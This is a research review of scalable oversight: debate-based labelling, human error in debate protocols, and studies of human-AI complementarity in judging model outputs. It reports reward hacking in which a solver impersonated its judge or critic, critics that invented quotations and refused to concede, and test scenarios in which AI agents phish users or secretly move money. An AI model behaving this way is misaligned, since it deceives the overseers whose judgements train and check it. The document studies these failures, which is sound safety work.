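Outcome labels can also reward bad reasoning. Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It reasons soundly on 60 and gets them all right. Its reasoning on the other 40 is flawed, but it gets half of them right by luck. Of the 80 rewarded answers, 20 rest on flawed reasoning, which training will strengthen. A judge who reads the steps could catch the flaws, though reading them takes longer. She may also reject a sound step because she doesn't understand it, which would limit the system to methods that people can follow.

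Ought's *Iterated Decomposition*, from 2023, put the idea into practice. A developer writes a program in which a language model answers a series of small questions about a scientific paper, then compares the program's final answers with an expert's. When an answer is wrong, the developer looks through the record of every step, finds the one that failed, and repairs it by splitting it further or giving it more of the text. Ought reported that accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% at assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about papers in language processing. The slow judgement is the developer's diagnosis of what failed. The developer uses it to repair the program rather than to reward the model, so the model has no opportunity to learn how to please the developer.

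### Labels from a debate

A language model can produce labels far faster than people, but it may be a poor judge of a stronger model's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate makes the labels more accurate. A proposer answered a question, a critic said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong.

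The experiments used 976 programming problems, with a set of tests as the ground truth, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a solver must work out the rule behind a pattern of coloured squares. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the main comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer argued for its own answer with no critic. A simpler baseline gave the judge only the answer, as in ordinary AI grading.

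Judges were scored by macro-F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for finding correct answers with the F1 for finding incorrect ones. Averaging the two penalises judges who approve everything. If 70% of answers are correct, such a judge is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.41.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
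| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant, but the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, debate reduced the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. Approving a wrong answer is the more harmful mistake in training, since it teaches a model to repeat that answer.

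Elasky and colleagues explain the split by arguing that a pair improves only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three pairs that improved, judges worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a debate. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

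With five pairs, this is only a plausible hypothesis. Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot separate their effects from each other or from the effect of capability, since the successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum summary by the same team, attributes the gains to the judge being above a threshold of capability.

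The critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. Judges in the successful pairs came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. A developer who cared only about accuracy on these questions could almost drop the judge and use the critic's opinion as the label. But these critics were not rewarded for winning. When training rewards a critic for persuading the judge, its opinion is much less trustworthy, and the judge has to guard against being misled.

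### Training on the verdicts

Elasky and colleagues did not train anything on their labels, but Arnesen, Rein and Michael had earlier trained debaters on questions about a text hidden from the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. Training a lone consultant to win produced no such improvement.

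In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model at Google DeepMind on competition mathematics. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In the baseline, a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, rewarded with the share of votes that went against the solver. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

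The baseline model soon learned to manipulate the judge by writing comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

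That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers. Staying at the peak matters more in practice than the modest two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop.

Part of this stability may come from slower training. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so at any step the solver had been under less pressure to exploit the judge. Running the baseline at the same reduced rate would show how much this matters. Slower training is a less convincing explanation for the higher peak.

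The critics could also be dishonest. Without a word limit, they won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. In one version of the instructions, the team told critics to confirm correct solutions, but after training they rarely conceded anything, because they received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. When the team weakened the judge, critics invented quotations. Letting the solver reply then made the judge more reliable, though it had made no difference with the normal judge.

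Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment the same year. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton's team points out that the model could already solve most of the questions before training, and thinks this is why Wells's team limited how much it could reason.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because the solver only needs correct answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and a harsh critic lowers these figures to 40% and 5%. If 70% of solutions are correct, the judge's accuracy drops from 81% to about 57%. But correct solutions are still 35 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, down from 50, so the solver still has a good incentive to be correct. Anyone who used the same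 verdicts to decide which solutions to publish would be much worse off.

Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton's team found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. In an experiment they cite, Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating many answers and picking the best. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic brought little further improvement.

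### Why a shared mistake gets worse under training

Labellers' random mistakes do little lasting harm because they average out as the number of labels grows. A reward model also can't learn them as a pattern, so the system has little to exploit.

A mistake that most labellers share is a pattern, and the reward model will learn it. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and judges score them 8 out of 10. Another 39% are plainly wrong and score 5. The last 1% are wrong but so persuasive that every judge gives them 9. A simple way to optimise is to write several drafts and keep the one with the highest score:

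| Drafts | Correct | Persuasive but wrong | Plainly wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 39% | 6.8 |
| 5 | 94% | 5% | 1% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0% | 8.6 |

Optimisation helps a great deal at first because it removes the plainly wrong answers, but then it increasingly selects the persuasive ones. The score rises throughout, as it did in the mathematics baseline. Collecting a thousand more labels per answer would only confirm that judges give the persuasive answers a score of 9.

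New labels from the same judges don't help either. They correct a reward model that predicts the judges' opinions badly, but here its predictions are already perfect. A slower and better-informed judge could find the flaw, and she should look for it in the optimised answers. She has about a 10% chance of seeing any persuasive wrong answers in ten random drafts, but she should expect about six among ten answers that each scored highest out of 100 drafts.

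### A computation that asks people questions

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) considers what a debate protocol would need to tolerate such errors. Irving co-wrote the original debate proposal and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute.

He imagines an enormous computation, M, that would give a safe answer if anyone could run it in full. M breaks a question into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones again, until it reaches questions for a human, H, at the leaves of the tree. Debate is a way of checking the result without running all of M. The usual theory assumes that M is safe with the answers H really gives, which means M must work around every mistake H makes. Irving replaces this with a weaker assumption: if questions x come from a distribution μ, then

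H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them.

Irving makes a debate robust to mistakes in the human's answers without anyone having to know which answers are wrong. The sceptical debater, Bob, can choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and rewrite the human's answers to them as he likes. His opponent, Alice, can win only if her argument holds whatever Bob rewrites. Such an argument also holds despite the human's real mistakes, provided they affect no more than a fraction ε of the questions.

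It is hard to decide which questions to count. If μ covers the questions people ordinarily meet, H may be wrong on only 1% of them. But trained debaters choose what H has to answer, and they may steer towards strange questions where people do badly. With a million ordinary questions, an ε of 1% permits 10,000 wrong answers, and an argument that relies on 200 human answers could draw all 200 from those. Measuring mistakes on the questions debaters ask would avoid this, but the measurement would have to be updated as training changed the debaters.

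The same figures show why the rule can be too strict. If Bob picks his set after seeing the topic, he can rewrite all 200 answers and use only a fiftieth of his allowance. Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in a comment. He also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment, since many of the questions people would have to answer have no ground truth.

Irving gave two answers. For some questions, a team with more time and expertise can produce a better judgement, and the gap between the team's judgements and H's gives some information about ε. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It measures how cautious the system can be while still making progress on useful work, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

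The first answer gives slow judgement a direct but time-consuming use. To be 95% confident that H is wrong on no more than 1% of questions, a team would have to check about 300 randomly chosen questions and find no mistakes. At five hours each, that is 1,500 hours of work, and the team would still miss any mistake it shares with H.

A single error rate also leaves out how errors vary. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under somebody's influence, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. In *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, argue more broadly that alignment needs the cognitive and social sciences, because every stage of training relies on human judgements whose properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five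 bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise to check an answer.

Time and assistance might ease several of these problems. Conflicting values are different, because two careful people can reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. Irving's assumption requires a correct answer that H could get wrong, so when values conflict, somebody must first decide whose judgement counts.

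### Slow judgements as a test standard

A benchmark needs far fewer labels than training does, so labellers can spend longer on each one. For each of OpenAI's 40 books, two labellers each spent at least 13 hours reading and writing before they rated anything, which adds up to over 1,000 hours. Anyone who uses such a benchmark needs to know who made the judgements, how long they took and how often they disagreed.

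The two readers of each book agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time. If there is a right answer and each reader independently finds it with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 80% when p is about 0.89. Under these assumptions, even a perfect judge would agree with a single reader only 89% of the time, so a higher figure would mean that a system had learned that reader's tastes. If the readers tend to make the same mistakes, they could agree 80% of the time while being right less than 89% of the time. They followed the same guidelines, so they probably share some habits.

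A benchmark that reports only the average of two ratings hides disagreement between the readers. A summary that both readers rate 4 is mediocre, while one that gets a 2 and a 6 may have a fault that only one reader noticed. If the benchmark keeps both ratings, with the readers' reasons and the time each took, a third person can check for that fault.

Automatic tests need slow checking too. Elasky and colleagues rejected most of the benchmarks they examined because models had already mastered them or the labels were unreliable. While running debates on another set of programming problems, BigCodeBench, they found places where the tests did not match the written task and built a corrected version. A critic who points out a real fault in a program will seem mistaken if the tests miss it. So when a judge disagrees with an answer key, someone has to examine both before counting the disagreement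 as the judge's error.

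## From 2022: giving the judge AI assistance

A person who judges AI systems can also get help from one. An assistant might look things up for her, point out flaws or suggest answers. This is useful only if she can tell good help from bad, because if she accepts whatever the assistant says, her verdict adds nothing to the assistant's own.

### Sandwiching and the first AI critics

To test such help, researchers need a task that the judge cannot do well alone but that has a trustworthy answer key. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which the model knows more than the non-experts taking part but less than experts. The non-experts try to answer correctly with the model's help, and nobody may consult an expert until the end, when the experts' answers serve as the key. If the non-experts' answers come close to that key, people can get reliable answers from a system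 that knows more than they do.

In Bowman's sandwiching study, non-experts helped by a model beat both the model alone and unaided people. But Recchia's reanalysis suggested that they may have just copied the model whenever they didn't know the answer. A sandwiching study therefore needs to show what people did on the questions the model got wrong.

Other researchers trained models to write critiques for the judge to read. William Saunders, who had run Ought's film-review experiment, and colleagues reported in 2022 that these critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed (cited in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). CriticGPT, a 2024 model, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone (cited in Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). Also in 2024,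 Si and colleagues found that a language model's explanations made fact-checkers faster but led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Since CriticGPT, most of the work has been on achieving it when the AI is the better judge.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's work raters should see. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each labelled accurate or inaccurate by high-quality raters. The fact-checker split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common rating, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the fact-checker's confidence.

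The model was right 87.7% of the time, individual raters 75.1%, and a majority of five or six raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority of raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdict on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because those sentences were only 15% of the total, and the raters were about 11 points better on them. It may also be slightly inflated, since the team chose a cut-off that gave some of the best results on these same sentences.

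Next, ten separate groups of about 72 people rated the uncertain sentences. One group worked unaided and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. Only showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, produced a statistically significant improvement. These raters were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. When the model's rating was right, they scored 79.3% and unaided raters 71.3%. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters (64.0% against 61.5%).

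Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts reached 84–86% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made raters worse when the model was wrong. Another group saw two chains of reasoning for opposite verdicts, a one-turn version of debate. This neither helped nor harmed them. The quotations probably worked better because a good quotation is still useful when the model draws the wrong conclusion from it.

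The team then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the model alone. This is good evidence of complementarity, but the quotations' contribution is less clear, because the unaided ratings came from an earlier round and the raters were improving. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and combining the model with unaided raters gave 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing raters the model's full output made them worse.

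Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, but the raters had also slowed down. They completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first round and an average of 13 an hour across four experiments in the last round. Some of the later raters had assistance to read, which could explain some of the extra time. Still, part of the improvement may come from spending longer on each sentence.

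### Routing questions to a person or a model

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect on other kinds of judgement. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, web searches, long texts, puzzles and deception. For the deception questions, people read a record of an AI assistant's behaviour and judged whether the behaviour was suspicious.

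GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times. More than 420 people recruited online also answered questions, with at least three people per question. On average, a person answered 18 questions in 53 minutes, or about three minutes each. People could use the web and other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone, so "unassisted" means only that the researchers provided no help.

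The team dropped one source because the model was 98% accurate on it, and used 40% of the remaining questions to set up its routing rules. On the other 952 questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from three people was right 49.9% of the time.

Confidence-based routing uses the model's answer when the model is confident and the human answer otherwise. Because stated confidence may be badly calibrated, the team fitted a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy. They then chose the threshold that worked best on the set-up questions. Other versions of the rule also took into account how confident the people were.

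The best combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone, a difference of about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimated that their study had 5.4% power, meaning a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of this size. If there were no gain, the test would still give a false positive 5% of the time, so the study could hardly distinguish a gain this small from none. The team had planned for 90% power, but based that plan on the larger gain Jain and colleagues had found.

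The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. The actual routers fell far short because the model's confidence did not reliably identify those questions.

AUROC, a common measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was about 0.8 on 191 questions from eight of the sources, but about 0.5 on the deception questions, no better than chance. Recalibration cannot fix this. If right and wrong answers both come with 90% confidence, changing every 90% to 60% leaves them just as hard to tell apart.

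Deception was also the area where people helped most. In one set of conversations with an AI tutor that had a hidden aim, people noticed its attempts to find out a researcher's email address, which the model missed, but overlooked suspicious links that the model flagged. This suggests routing conversations to people or the model by type of threat instead of by confidence. But the team found the pattern by reading the errors afterwards, so it needs testing on new conversations.

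### Showing people the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance on 191 questions where the model was least confident. They reported results for the 122 questions they had not used to set up the routing. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individuals were right 38.3% of the time with this help and 28.4% without it. Majority votes improved less, from 43 correct answers without the help to 47 with it.

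Most of the benefit came on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly by itself, where individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). On the 76 questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be due to chance. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. The evidence for this is weaker than in the fact-checking study, because people did not become less accurate where the model was wrong. The 12-point gap between the two gains is also not significant. Its margin of error is about 14 points, and the true margin is probably wider because three people answered each question.

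The team read the individual questions and concluded that suggestions helped when they made an answer easier to check. For example, a reader who has a suggestion about a long story knows what to look for. On tedious questions, people seemed to use the suggestion to avoid the work, even when careful people without help had found the right answer.

### Splitting a question between a person and a model

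In the other kind of assistance, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones, answered them all and gave each answer a confidence score. People had to answer the subtasks that scored below 0.8, about one in five, and could comment on the rest. The model then combined all the answers into a final one in a single step.

The table shows how many majority answers were correct, converted from the percentages that Xu and colleagues report:

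| | Questions | Unassisted people | Two likeliest answers | Subtask delegation | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web searches) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 11 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
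| Deception (three sources) | 17 | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. Delegation's ten-point gain over unassisted people on FACTS Search comes from two questions, and its 25-point gain on QuALITY comes from four. How the method worked on each task is more informative than the scores.

A typical FACTS Search question asks who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. It splits into two lookups, and the model passed nearly half of such subtasks to people, who could search the web. On QuALITY, it gave people only 0.5% of the subtasks. Xu and colleagues think the split helped people focus on the relevant passages. But accuracy with delegation was exactly the same as the model's alone, so delegation may just have replaced people's answers with the model's.

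GPQA questions were harder to split into subtasks because they require an expert to satisfy several constraints at once, such as interpreting a molecule's spectrum while working out its symmetry. On some questions, the model answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, passed none to people, and still reached a wrong answer. People can't catch a model's confident mistakes if they see only the subtasks on which it has low confidence.

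Delegation got every question about deception wrong. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have got about half of them right. A score of zero suggests that many of the final answers did not address the question. In one conversation, a tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheets and payments.

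Better instructions might fix this. The team suggests telling the model to check, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour matches its stated goal. Without the 17 deception questions, the four methods score nearly the same, with 34, 34, 36 and 32 correct answers out of 105.

It is also unclear whether people saw the model's answers. Xu and colleagues describe a screen that displayed the model's answer to each subtask, but they attribute the lack of over-reliance under delegation to people not seeing the model's answers.

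The 8.9% figure is specific to these raters, who were all lay people, and to the one small model used. Experts would probably have corrected more of the model's mistakes on GPQA, and a stronger model would have made fewer mistakes to correct.

### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

In October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues published a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions and compared them with answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. They wanted tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems and that both people and models often get wrong. They reviewed more than forty benchmarks and kept eight, rejecting many of the others because models had nearly mastered them.

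People and Sonnet were about equally accurate, at 62.5% and 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect router between them would have reached 78.0%. A second model is not a full substitute for a person, because Sonnet and Gemini tended to make the same mistakes and perfect routing between them would have gained less.

The team tested real routing on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–model pairing. Even when they used the test results to choose the best routing rule for each combination, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

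The results for assistance are more troubling. One group of raters saw Sonnet's three likeliest answers in random order, without confidence scores. Another used a new version of subtask delegation with Gemini, in which the model explained why each subtask mattered. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, while people who saw its suggestions were right only 20.6% of the time. The corresponding figures for delegation with Gemini were 36.2% and 21.8%. At 20.6%, people would correct Sonnet on about 7% of all questions instead of 12.7%, so even a perfect router would reach only about 72% accuracy.

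Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. In a dataset about lying models, Sonnet's first choice was sometimes wrong while one of its other suggestions was right. In these cases, people who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the screen did not show which answer Sonnet preferred. Perhaps Sonnet explained its preferred answer more persuasively.

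Shi and colleagues warn that their comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop. The assistants also could not search the web, which may be why suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on FACTS, where unassisted people did much better.

In Xu's experiment, suggestions did not make people less accurate on questions the model got wrong. This is probably because unassisted people got only 19% of those questions right, so there were few correct answers for the suggestions to change.

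### Checking an AI's claim as an interactive proof

A person questioning an AI also needs to know when she has checked enough to accept its claim. Zhang and colleagues propose a rule based on interactive proofs from complexity theory, in which a verifier with little computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power to test its claims. The standard theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, but Zhang and colleagues' verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. She questions a single model, as in consultancy, but counts only her own checks as evidence, not the model's arguments.

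The rule uses two error bounds for each round. The first, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when she does it correctly. The second, c, is the lowest probability that she does it correctly. In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes, so the probability that a false claim passes the round is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

She starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ whenever a check passes. If any check fails, she rejects the claim. She accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. For a false claim, the expected score never rises above 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20, for example, is at most 1 in 20. This bound holds however the model answers, even if it adapts to her earlier questions.

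Suppose a model claims to have multiplied two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. A method called Freivalds' check multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product fails at least half the time, so q is 0.5. If the person does the check correctly 95% of the time, then

q̄ = 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

Her score is about 1.9 after the first pass, then 3.6, 6.9, 13.2 and 25.1 after the next four. If she tolerates a 5% risk, the threshold is 20, so she needs five passes.

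A true claim also has to pass all five checks. If the model gives a usable response with probability at least a in each round, the probability of accepting a true claim after n checks is at least (ac)ⁿ. With a = 0.99, this is (0.99 × 0.95)⁵, or about 74%. Extra checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but give a true one more chances to fail, as in Ought's trees, where every step had to pass. Raising c from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the guaranteed minimum to 90% with the same five checks. Making each check easier to do correctly can therefore help more than adding checks.

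Zhang and colleagues use the same example to show when dividing a review helps. Under one set of assumptions, a person who multiplies the matrices directly gets the right answer 93.8% of the time, so her risk of accepting a false claim is up to 6.2%. If she instead makes five random checks that take the same total effort, the risk falls to 3.3%, and she still accepts a true claim at least 91% of the time. But these reliability figures come from an assumed model of mental effort. If direct multiplication is assumed to be half as difficult, its risk falls to 3.4%, within the 5% limit.

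Random checks are much less useful when an error would show up in only one place. Suppose an organiser is reviewing a conference schedule with 100 requirements, one of which is that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting it, so q is 0.99. With c = 0.9, q̄ is 0.991 and she needs 332 passes. Checking every requirement twice would be quicker, since it takes 200 checks and misses a single failure only 1% of the time if her mistakes are independent. Random checks are also weak against a long argument with one hidden flaw, the problem that defeated OpenAI's human debaters.

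Establishing c is also hard because it has to hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, so an average success rate is not enough. Suppose 95% of reviewers do every matrix check correctly, while the other 5% misunderstand the procedure and pass everything. The average is still 95%, but the chance that a false claim passes five checks is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵, or about 8%. More checks cannot bring it below 5%, because the reviewers who misunderstand the procedure will pass those too.

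Nobody has tested the scheme with people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model questioned another, without the evidence score or prescribed checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers to GPQA. Of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the rest. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones. The outcome seems to depend on whether the verifier can understand what it is checking.

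### Designing a test of AI assistance

Unlike the researchers who tested debate on people, Jain's and Xu's teams did not record each person's unaided judgement before showing the help. Future studies should record it, partly because a router can still use the unaided answer when the assistance has led the person to repeat the model's mistake. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier research found that requiring an initial decision can also reduce over-reliance.

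Experiments should report accuracy separately for the questions that the AI gets wrong. In Shi's experiment, delegation raised overall accuracy by two points, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell by 14. Anyone who saw only the overall figure would have concluded that delegation helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 22%, an experiment needs about 160 questions that the AI gets wrong, with a different person answering each one in each condition. If the model is 95% accurate, finding that many takes about 3,200 questions.

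Researchers should also measure time. If people take twice as long with assistance, they should be compared with unassisted people who spend the same amount of time. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time did not consistently improve accuracy, but their study was not designed to vary time. An experiment could give people either three or thirty minutes, with and without assistance. People with three minutes may accept a suggestion because they don't have time to check it.

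Some tasks need experts as raters. On the GPQA questions in Xu's full test set, lay people answered 44% correctly and the model 68%. Someone who can't read a molecular spectrum has little chance of noticing that a model has misread one, however clearly the screen presents its answer. Experimenters could give lay people and experts the same questions and the same help. If lay people with help do as well as experts without it, the help can replace expertise on that task. If only the experts catch the model's mistakes, the task still needs experts, and routing can save their time only if it sends them the questions the model gets wrong.
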